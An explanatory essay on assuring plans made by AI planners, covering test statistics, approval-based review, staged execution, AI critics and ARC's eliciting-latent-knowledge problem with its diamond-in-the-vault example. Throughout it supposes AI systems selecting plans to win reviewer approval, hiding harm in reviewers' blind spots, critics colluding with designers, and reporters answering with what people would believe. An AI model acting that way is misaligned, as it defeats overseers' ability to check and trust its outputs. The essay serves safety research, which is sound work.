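# Assuring plans made by AI: what reading the plan can show, and when the activations behind it must be read too

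## Plans, activations and what engineers mean by assurance

AI planning is the use of an AI system to work out a course of action, such as a construction schedule, a series of laboratory steps, or a program that will run on other people's computers. The system that generates and selects the course of action is the planner. Most planners of current interest are neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on data and not from hand-written rules. Before people carry out such a plan, they want assurance, which in engineering means justified confidence that a system has a stated property, backed by evidence that others can check. They can look for this evidence in the plan and in the computation inside the planner that led to it. Some researchers hold that assurance needs both. Others think that the plan and the planner's record can be enough, or that neural networks are still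 too hard to read for requiring both to be of much use.

Suppose a town's water company asks two AI systems how to replace a worn pump without cutting off the hospital, and both print the same twelve steps. The first system found them by predicting whether each candidate plan would keep the hospital's water on. The second found them by predicting whether the company's engineers would approve each plan, because its training had rewarded approval.

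The plans are identical, so they give identical results if the company follows them to the letter. But how much the engineers may conclude about the parts they cannot check depends on which system wrote the plan, and nobody could tell that from the twelve steps alone. Suppose step seven depends on how an old valve behaves at low pressure, which nobody at the company knows. If the first system wrote the plan, step seven is some evidence that the valve will hold, because the search would have dropped plans that broke it. The same step from the second system is evidence only that engineers tend not to object to steps like it. The difference between the systems also matters for the next plan, and for any step that leaves the planner to settle the details later ("adjust the pressure as needed").

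### From an input to a plan

Most current AI planners are built on language models, which are a kind of neural network. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers using weights. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with every input. The network then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule picks one, and the program adds it to the text and runs the computation again. A twelve-step plan takes a few hundred of these rounds.

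Whoever runs the network can copy every activation, but the numbers come without labels. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs scored well, and nobody assigned a meaning to any particular number. Interpretability is the study of what these internal computations represent and do.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is part of the output, meaning everything the system emits that people can read without examining its internals, though it resembles a record of those internals. The model produces the reasoning token by token, just as it produces the plan. Each written token goes back in as input, so the reasoning can affect later steps, but the text does not contain the activations that produced it. If the second water planner writes that step seven keeps the hospital supplied, the sentence could be there because engineers like to read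 it.

Evidence from inputs and outputs alone is black-box evidence, and this includes a close reading of the chain of thought. Evidence from activations or weights is white-box evidence.

### The product and how it was made

Engineers in safety-critical industries often justify their confidence in a system with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems, describes assurance cases as documents that combine requirements, designs and safety analyses to form an argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, name claims, argument and evidence as the three ingredients. For the pump, the top claim might be that carrying out the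 plan will not interrupt the hospital's supply. Narrower claims about the valves, the temporary pipework and the planner would support it, each with its own evidence, so that a critic could find where the argument is weak.

A safety case is no substitute for the knowledge it is supposed to convey. Barrett and colleagues warn that safety cases may not reflect real understanding, partly because people write them under time pressure and partly because AI tools can now generate coherent-looking text about matters no human has understood. A safety case drafted by an AI system is itself an AI output, so it needs checking too.

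Safety engineers also distinguish evidence about a product from evidence about the process that made it. An X-ray that finds no cracks in a weld is evidence about the product, while the welder's certificate and the written procedure are evidence about the process. Both are useful, but process evidence is weaker than people tend to assume. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quantify this in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and an observer began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they found no accepted measure of similarity for software.

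Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) added in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that good practice bears on whether a program contains any faults, but is not direct evidence that the program fails less often than a given rate.

How these categories apply to AI planners depends on what one takes the product to be. If it is the plan, the planner's computation is the process that made it, and activations are process evidence. If it is the planner, activations are part of the product and training is the process. The engineering tradition therefore has no ready-made rule that a plan needs white-box evidence. An engineer who X-rays a weld examines the part that will bear the load, whereas someone who reads activations to check a fixed twelve-step plan examines the system that produced it. The comparison with the X-ray fits better when the planner will go on acting.

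### How much a clean record can show

The most familiar product evidence is a test, and for black-box tests the limit on what a clean record can support is simple to derive. Let a system fail with probability p on each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

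For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so p ≈ 3/n. Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered; *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives it for samples larger than 30. Three hundred clean trials support a failure rate under one in a hundred, at 95% confidence. A claim of under one in a million needs about three million clean trials. (The 95% means that a system with a worse rate would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the system is good depends also on what one had reason to believe beforehand.)

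Aviation ran into this problem long ago. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to run a system to see a single failure if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They found that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it fails within the next 1,000.

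Cheaper computing has helped since then. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that very long simulated tests had become feasible, and that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the equipment that judges each result can be trusted. For plans, judging the results is the harder part. A computer can generate three million pump-replacement plans over a weekend, but somebody or something has to establish which would have worked.

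The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that test inputs be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and noted that nobody knew how to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. Estimates can also go wrong by assuming that results are independent. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study tests in which an AI agent attempts the separate stages of a dangerous task and fails every time. In their example of how multiplying the stages' success rates can mislead, one hidden condition, present in 1% of campaigns, decides whether all of an agent's attempts succeed. Fresh tests of each stage will show a 1% success rate. For a two-stage task, multiplying gives one chance in 10,000, but the true figure is one in 100, because the same condition decides success at both stages. A planner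 with an unstated objective that becomes active only in some circumstances would behave like this.

Even with well-behaved trials, the same clean record can support very different claims. In another example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an agent has failed ten times at each of four stages, and the testers want at most a 1% chance that it ever completes the task. The record supports that limit for at least 169 attempts if every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. All of this assumes that success rates in the prepared tests are at least as high as those in deployment, and the researchers stress that the tests do not check this.

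Readers often can't apply 3/n directly to the zeros that AI developers publish. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several. One OpenAI result covers repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counts tasks, each attempted up to thirty times. A report on Google's Gemini uses five to thirty attempts, depending on the task.

Testing still works well for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% or more takes 299 prompts with no harmful answer, and AdvBench, a public set of prompts for such tests, has 520. But 520 prompts do little to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in two thousand. If none of them produced a harmful answer, someone who had thought the two rates equally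 likely would still give the worse one a probability of about 44%.

In Kaur's analysis, a test's value depends on how sharply it separates good systems from bad ones. If a procedure exposes 90% of bad systems and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, a single run that finds nothing is worth about as much as 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. These percentages are hypothetical, and Kaur does not discuss activations, but they indicate how sharply white-box evidence would have to separate systems. Reading activations would be worth thousands of test plans if it separated the two water planners this well, and nothing if it flagged both equally often.

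Butler and Finelli also considered evidence from inside a system, in the form of a model of its internal structure. The favoured design at the time had several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote. The calculated reliability was very high, provided that the versions failed independently. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, rejected that assumption because the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Voting programs are very different from the contents of a neural network, so the result does not transfer directly, but it does show that evidence from inside a system can depend on an assumption that is as hard to test as the original claim.

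Another response is to rely less on the software. The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms. The water company could likewise keep a tanker at the hospital.

### Three grounds for trusting a planner

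Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has sorted the possible grounds for trust. He imagined people about to launch an artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most of the intellectual work humans do) on a task with enormous consequences, and asked what could justify even 50% confidence that it would go well.

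Assurance can come from output evaluation, where people know what the system will do in enough detail that its motives no longer matter. In the clearest case, the system only produces plans, and people have reviewed the plan and are confident that it works. Assurance can also come from cognitive interpretability. People may be unsure what the system will do, but they understand how it arrived at its plan, including which options it searched and what it took into account, well enough to expect a good result. The third source is heavy precedent. The system has done many similar tasks, its makers have trained out the faults that appeared, and the new task is similar enough to the old ones for that record to apply.

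The 3/n rule applies mostly to precedent. It doesn't limit output evaluation, since a reviewer who can fully verify a plan needs no track record, though Soares doubts that people can do this for the plans that matter most. He was pessimistic about precedent, output evaluation and interpretability, but least sure of his pessimism about interpretability. His case against precedent rests largely on his belief that an early system of this kind could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, so no safe rehearsal would resemble the real event. Someone who expects slower progress, with many intermediate tasks, has more reason to rely on the track record.

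Soares also pointed out that the grounds for assurance overlap. People who trust a method for reading a network's cognition usually do so because it gave right answers where they already knew the truth, so they are relying on precedent again. If a method made no mistakes on 300 known cases, its error rate on similar cases is below about 1%, at 95% confidence.

It is still unclear when, if ever, justified confidence in an AI system's plan requires evidence from the planner's activations in addition to the plan, the written reasoning and the test records. The answer may depend on how much of the plan people can verify themselves and how serious a failure would be. It also depends on how reliably people can read activations, and whether they can build or confine planners in ways that make reading them unnecessary.

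## A plan that people approve before it is carried out

A company that doesn't trust its AI planner can let it write plans but not act on them. People read each plan, and nothing happens until somebody approves it.

Soares gave two examples of plans where he thought this kind of output evaluation would fail. In one, the plan is an enormous string of data. Reviewers decode it and find instructions for making strands of DNA, which supposedly code for a protein factory that could build a general-purpose factory working at the scale of molecules. The reviewers can read every letter of the sequence, but to approve it on its merits they would have to confirm that the strands do only this, and it is very hard to rule out everything else they might do.

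In the other example, the plan is to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, use them to make a protein factory, and then run more experiments with the factory. The plan is easy to understand, but it contains almost none of the decisions that matter, because the system will make them as the results come in. Soares compared such a plan to a tree rather than a story. People who approve it are relying on the system's future judgement, so they need a reason to trust that judgement.

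### The argument in premises

These examples, together with the water planner that predicts approval, suggest an argument with three premises:

1. Reviewers cannot trace the plan's consequences well enough to rule out serious harm.
2. The plan leaves important choices for the planner to make later.
3. The planner may have selected the plan because reviewers would approve it.

Approval alone therefore does not justify confidence in the outcome. People also need evidence about the planner. This evidence can come from activations, but it can also come from a long record on similar tasks, or from the source code if an ordinary program selects the plan.

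If reviewers cannot trace a plan's consequences, or if the plan defers choices, something will happen that nobody has checked. Selection for approval makes this gap in the review more dangerous, because it makes harmful plans more likely to have their harm in the unchecked part. Selection for approval does no damage if the review has no gap.

A reader can check every step of a short mathematical proof, and the proof leaves nothing to decide later. For example, an odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the sum of two odd numbers is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. Even a system that aimed only for approval would need a correct proof to get it from a careful reader. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives factoring as another case. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from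 the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. An unreliable source does no harm here because a wrong answer can be rejected just as quickly.

Mathematicians can miss a flaw in a proof even when nobody has tried to hide it. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which concerns the number of colours needed for a map, contained a subtle flaw, yet mathematicians generally accepted the proof for eleven years. Computers can check long proofs more reliably, but they can check a plan this way only if somebody first states in mathematics what the plan has to achieve.

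Most plans have less in common with the short proof:

| Plan | Can reviewers trace what it will do? | Does it defer choices to the planner? | Does selection for approval matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short proof | Yes | No | No |
| Twelve-step pump replacement | Mostly, but not the old valve in step seven | A few, such as adjusting the pressure | Yes, for the valve and the adjustments |
| DNA sequence | No | No, the sequence is fixed | Yes |
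| "Build a lab, experiment, then decide" | Only the first steps | Nearly all of them | Yes |

### What selection does to the value of approval

An example with invented numbers shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a planner can generate 1,000 plans for a task, and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewers approve every good plan and miss 5% of the harmful ones.

If the planner submits a plan at random, the chance that it is harmful and the reviewers approve it is 10/1,000 × 0.05, or 0.05%. Since the reviewers approve all the good plans, harmful plans make up almost the same share of the plans they approve, about one in 2,000.

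Now suppose that the planner submits whichever plan the reviewers would rate highest, and that harmful plans rate highest when the reviewers miss the harm. The submitted plan is then harmful whenever the reviewers would miss at least one of the ten. If each miss is independent of the others, they would catch all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, which is about 60%. So the plan they approve is harmful about 40% of the time:

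1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The review is the same in both cases, but the change in selection multiplies the risk by about 800. The company couldn't detect the difference by testing its reviewers, because if it mixed known harmful plans into a random sample and counted how many the reviewers approved, it would measure a 5% miss rate either way.

Searching through more candidate plans increases the risk. With 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are harmful, a random plan that passes review is still harmful about 0.05% of the time, but the highest-rated plan that passes is harmful over 99% of the time. Better reviewers help, though perhaps less than one would hope. With the original 1,000 candidates, cutting the miss rate from 5% to 1% lowers the risk for the highest-rated plan from 40% to just under 10%.

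The 40% figure assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent and that the harmful plans they miss get the highest ratings. If the reviewers have a single blind spot that hides either all ten harmful plans or none of them, the risk is 5%, which is still a hundred times the risk of drawing a plan at random. If the missed plans rated no better than good ones, choosing by rating would be much like drawing at random, and the risk would fall to about 0.05%.

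Reviewers may rate flawed plans highly, because a plan that is wrong about one thing can look better on everything else. For example, a plan to replace a pump costs less and finishes two days sooner if it leaves out the temporary pipework, and reviewers who don't understand what the pipework was for will prefer it. How often real planners make this kind of error is an empirical question.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and Buhl of the UK's AI Security Institute discuss using AI agents to do alignment research, meaning research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. They argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect the mistakes to look unlike human ones, which would make a reviewer's experience with human colleagues less useful. They are concerned with tasks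 that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

Other alignment tasks come with a ready-made check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each try to train one fault out of a model, such as deception or a tendency to flatter users. Fixes are scored on benchmarks set in advance, so an agent gains nothing by writing a persuasive report, but it can still gain from a fix that improves the score without curing the fault. If an agent tries many fixes and keeps the best-scoring one, the arithmetic above applies to the benchmark's blind spots instead of the reviewers'.

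### Systems that only plan

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had a written conversation about planners that never act. Soares moderated. Ngo, the more optimistic of the two, asked Yudkowsky to suppose that a system could make much better plans than any human but only wrote them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select its plans. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read a superintelligent system's DNA sequences and retype them into an email, compared with letting the system send them straight to a laboratory.

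Ngo correctly guessed part of the reasoning, which was that a planner trained on people's feedback may end up picking plans by predicted approval, as the second water planner did. Yudkowsky replied that a planner without this fault could still be dangerous. It would still output plans that, when people follow them, lead to outcomes that score highly on some measure, and he said the danger comes from searching for such plans, whoever carries them out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a follow-up to the exchange, records a similar thought, that it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that leaves out the ones that kill everyone.

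Ngo then proposed a planner that solves hypothetical problems. It takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a plan, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its own situation. Yudkowsky granted that this would be noticeably less dangerous, but he doubted that ordinary training would reliably produce such a planner. He also pointed out that anyone could describe the real world to it as the next hypothetical problem.

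Ngo also hoped that training could produce planners that spend 99% of their time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan, for instance by limiting them to short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design molecular machines. To show the problem with relying on short plans, he gave the example of a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world, which is perfectly safe but useless. A short plan is useful only if it was hard to find, and in his view the danger comes from the power of the search that found it.

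Some of this disagreement was about how capable the planner would be. Ngo had in mind systems that plan and do research beyond human ability, but not by an unlimited margin, and he thought Yudkowsky was picturing much more advanced ones. Both treated mathematics as a special case. Yudkowsky said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem would save the world, he would turn to that approach immediately. His argument about search is also weaker for replacing a pump, where there are few options and the engineers know most of them.

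The following year, Yudkowsky stated the case against checking more bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). A system smarter than its reviewers considers options they would not think of, and its outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands. He compared the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century studying the design of an air conditioner. They would not know why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physics they have never heard of. He argued that if people can work out all the effects of a system's actions beforehand, the system must be much weaker than they are in that field.

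This last claim is too strong as a general rule. A machine that factored 1,000-digit numbers would far outperform people, but they could still check every answer. The claim is more plausible for plans in the physical world, and Yudkowsky was writing about very ambitious plans to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Engineers usually need much less than a full account of a plan's effects. The water company has to know that the hospital will have water, and it can be confident of that if a tanker is parked outside, even if it doesn't understand the old valve.

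### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his view, it conflicts with practical experience of research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. His examples included computer science papers, physics theories, software and computer chips. Many people can recognize a good paper that they could never have written.

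In some of these cases, however, the checker can try the finished product. Christiano's software reviewer can run the program, and he called the chip case completely clear if one can experiment on the chip. People who approve a plan before it is carried out have only the design to check. Christiano thought it almost certain that checking is easier for designs too, but said he had less first-hand experience with them.

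John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and that a checker without expertise will not know them. He also gave a mathematical counterexample to the idea that checking is easier than producing. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

Christiano answered that a reviewer can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, just as someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the first is too close to call. Approval has the advantage that reviewers can reject a plan merely because it is unclear. But as Wentworth pointed out, it gives little protection if the planner is looking for plans that seem clear but aren't.

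Christiano responded that people can easily recognise a hidden flaw once somebody shows it to them. In results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that misbehave, he found that laypeople could follow the tricks fairly quickly when someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this proved little, because nobody would have noticed the flaws that people cannot recognise. He cited jury trials, which he considers wildly unreliable, as a sign that jurors can miss a hole in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer exposes it. Neither example is strong evidence about AI planners. The contest is the closer comparison, but people devised its tricks, and a computer can demonstrate what a program does by running it, which is not possible for most plans.

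In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traced much of his wider disagreement with Christiano about AI to this dispute. He wrote that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. His desk and chair, for example, could hold his neck at an awkward angle, and the pain would come too late for its cause to be obvious. Some readers objected that judging a chair by sitting in it is still far easier than making one. Wentworth replied that the properties people can easily verify don't usually include all the ones they care about. Even one property that is hard to verify is enough to block delegation if survival depends on it.

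The two positions are largely compatible. Christiano's examples make a good case that checking work often takes less effort than producing it, and when it does, people gain by delegating. But to approve a dangerous plan, reviewers need a miss rate that is low enough for the stakes, allowing for how the planner selected the plan. A review that takes a tenth of the effort of writing the plan can easily fall short of that. Much then depends on how many of the plans people want from AI come in a form they can check. Reviewers can always protect themselves by rejecting whatever they cannot trace, but then they lose the DNA sequence even if it is harmless, and they may have turned to the planner for plans like that.

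### Staged execution, simulation and AI critics

The obvious remedy for deferred choices is to approve a plan in stages. The planner builds the laboratory and reports its first results, and people then decide on the next step. A plan with ten decision points and three possible results at each can unfold in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways. Nobody could review all of those in advance, but with staged approval people make only ten decisions, each about a situation they can see.

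Staging also gives reviewers evidence about consequences, as long as harm shows up early and people can undo it. The water company can open the old valve slowly at three in the morning, with the tanker connected, and close it again if the pressure drops. But once workers have cut out the old pump, reversing the work may be as hard as finishing it. Reviewers could also approve ten stages that each look acceptable and miss harm that comes from the combination.

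Yudkowsky, like Soares, doubts that safe early stages can resemble the dangerous one, because a system that cannot overpower its operators has never had to choose whether to do so. This doubt matters for the systems they have in mind, which could kill everyone. But for a planner with limited powers and a job that people can interrupt, staged approval removes much of the problem with deferred choices.

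Simulation lets reviewers see a plan's consequences before anyone carries it out. It works well where people already understand the physics, as they do for water in pipes. It helps much less with the DNA sequence, because nobody can predict everything the resulting proteins would do, and any simulator would have to be built on the same incomplete knowledge.

A simulator is also another check that a planner can learn to pass. In the illustrative example, suppose a simulator misses 5% of harmful plans, independently of the human reviewers. A harmful plan then has a 0.25% chance of passing both checks. If the planner still submits the highest-rated plan that passes, the risk falls from 40% to about 2.5%. But if the simulator lacks the same valve data as the reviewers, it will miss the same plans, and the risk stays at 40%. The voting programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment also tended to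 fail together.

AI critics are systems that look for faults in another system's plan and report them to people. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explained the idea in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are poor at finding all the bugs in a piece of code, but they can judge much more easily whether a bug is real if a second model shows them the line and the input that triggers it. This method applies Christiano's point about hidden flaws. If a critic exposed 90% of the harmful plans that the reviewers would otherwise miss, the 40% in the example would drop to about 5%. Some researchers would go further and have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

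Yudkowsky expects critics to fail once they are capable enough. In *AGI Ruin* he describes a checker and a designer that want different things but make a deal. The checker lets a harmful design through in return for a share of the gains. He excludes systems of human-level intelligence from the strictest version of this argument, because each side has to be able to verify the other's commitment. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares raise a simpler difficulty with using one AI to monitor another's thoughts. A weak monitor will probably not understand what it reads, and one strong enough to understand is liable to be dangerous itself. The same dilemma applies to critics of plans.

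For current systems, shared blind spots are a more immediate worry than secret bargains. Bowkis and Buhl note that AI systems with common weights, data and training processes may make more correlated errors than people do. A critic that is a second copy of the planner could miss the same faults the planner missed. Developers can partly measure this by planting faults in plans and counting how many the critic finds, but they can only plant faults that someone has thought of.

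A critic also helps only when people can judge its complaint. If it reports a bug in a program, they can run the program to check. But if it reports that one of the proteins in the DNA plan will fold differently at body temperature, and the planner denies this, the reviewers may be unable to tell which system is right without making the protein. The planner may have computed the answer when it chose the sequence. If so, the answer is already somewhere in its activations.

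## The diamond in the vault and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

If a planner has worked out how a protein will fold but its output doesn't mention the answer, people need some way to extract it. Alignment researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses internally but does not state in its output. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* and introduced its standard example, a diamond in a vault. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded to work on the theory of AI alignment.

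### The predictor, the ratings and the search

The vault is a building full of sensors, locks and other machinery that can work together to stop even a skilled thief. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it in three steps:

1. A predictor, which is a neural network, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. It forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions.
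2. People rate such forecasts, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. A search program tries many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

Let v be the video so far, a a sequence of actions, P(v, a) the forecast and J the predicted rating. The search picks the a that maximises

J(P(v, a)).

This formula contains images and opinions about images, but the diamond itself appears nowhere in it.

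People can easily follow a plan to lock the doors. But the search also considers sequences of actions that are too complicated for anyone to follow, and people can judge those only by the forecast. One such sequence might trap the thief, while another might let the thief leave with the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Both forecasts show a diamond on its pedestal, so both sequences get the same rating.

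The predictor has to treat the two cases differently. It must somehow take the picture into account to forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Otherwise, it would forecast an empty pedestal. So its activations contain information about the theft, which the image hides. Christiano and his co-authors have no formal definition of a network knowing something, but they list signs of it, such as a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact and makes the forecasts more accurate.

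The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to have many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could defeat them all. They also think it is somewhat unstable for an owner to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They considered sending a person to look, but worried about systems that could incapacitate the visitor and write the report themselves. The water company doesn't have this worry about its pump planner, so an inspector with a pressure gauge would work well there.

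### Two reporters with the same score

The proposed remedy is to attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter takes the predictor's activations and a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and gives an answer. If the answers are honest, people can reject any plan for which the answer is no, even if they don't know how the theft would work.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to start by letting a weak AI operate the vault. The weak AI's plans are simple enough for people to follow, so they can label each case correctly. Training then adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly when the plans become too complicated to follow.

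Christiano and his co-authors describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human concepts. Suppose the predictor keeps a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of these descriptions fits. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions, and answers with that.

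| What happens | Is the diamond in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doors lock and the thief gives up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | No | No | No |
| The thief hangs a crooked photograph in front of the lens | No | No | No |
| The thief leaves a picture that nobody could detect | No | No | Yes |

People can label the cases in the top three rows, and both reporters get all of them right. The reporters differ only on the undetectable picture, where people would give the wrong label, so no amount of data that people can label correctly will distinguish the two reporters.

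When every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator get the same score, so nothing in the data favors the honest one. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel two cases in every hundred, the direct translator agrees with 98% of the labels, while a perfect human simulator copies the mistakes and agrees with all of them.

Training might still produce the direct translator for other reasons. Christiano and his co-authors found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. But they said it wasn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and they wanted a method that didn't depend on luck.

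If training produces the human simulator, the reporter will miss exactly the plans that people miss, so adding it does not reduce the owner's risk of approving a harmful plan.

### Training strategies and how they could fail

ARC looked for a better method by playing a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a world in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. This world can be unlikely, but it must be consistent.

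In one strategy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and writes the labels in their place. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator knows it isn't and labels the case correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer is penalized.

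The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred flaws. Its answers match the operator's labels every time. But when the vault's AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows, even the most thorough observer will miss it, and this reporter will answer that the diamond is safe.

AI assistants could teach people more science, so that they could understand more cases. But a predictor might learn some things in training with much less computation than research would need to find them in a form people understand. Christiano and his co-authors mention protein folding, where a network that predicts the shape could take much less computation to train than one that can also explain it. The reviewers of the DNA plan are in this situation.

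Another strategy penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. If training minimises

errors on the labelled cases + a penalty for the reporter's size,

and both reporters make no errors, the smaller one wins.

But the size of the human simulator depends only on how complicated people are, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the dictionary may keep growing. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, harder if it uses molecules, and harder still if it uses atoms or fields. The dictionary could eventually become larger than the human simulator, and the penalty would then favour the dishonest reporter.

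The team thought penalising the reporter's computing time was more promising. The direct translator can reuse results that the predictor has already computed, and this advantage might grow as the predictor does. The breaker can still win if a simulated human can answer the training questions with little computation, but the team could not rule out a set of questions hard enough to make direct translation faster than simulating a human.

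The last strategy relies on the predictor computing its forecast of the video last. An honest reporter can use earlier activations, once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond. A human simulator needs the forecast images because its answers depend on what people will see. Training therefore penalizes the reporter for all the computation behind each activation it reads.

To defeat this, the breaker imagines a careful thief who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it. A reporter can therefore finish before the honest one by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Its answer will be wrong whenever the thief takes the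 diamond.

These stories show that none of the strategies is guaranteed to work, though they don't show that any would fail on a real network. The lack of a guarantee matters because a search for highly rated plans will tend to find the cases the reporter gets wrong, just as it tends to find the cases human reviewers get wrong. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works in every such world.

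The team also described what they would do if they were suddenly given a powerful AI. They would train many reporters, with different data and different penalties, and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will most likely give the answer a person would have given, so an alarm that no person would have raised deserves attention even if only a few reporters raise it. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms. It also requires at least one reporter to catch the problem, and separately trained reporters may all miss it.

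### What an honest reporter would add to a plan

With an honest reporter, people can learn what the system predicts the plan will do. For the DNA sequence, the reviewers could ask whether the strands will make anything besides the protein factory, and for the pump, whether the old valve will hold. The answers would fill gaps in the review that reading the plan, however closely, could not.

They do not explain why the system chose the plan. In the vault example, anyone can find the reason by reading the code, because the search is an ordinary program that picks the plan with the highest predicted rating. Most current planners have no separate search program. When a language model proposes replacing a pump, it forecasts, evaluates and selects within the same layers, and the reason for its choice is as hard to find as anything else in its activations.

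One could also ask the reporter "Why this plan?", but training it to answer that is harder. People can label where a diamond is in an easy case, but they would struggle to label why a network preferred one plan to another, even when both plans are simple. Christiano and his co-authors deliberately kept to plain facts about the outside world and avoided claims about what the AI is trying to do.

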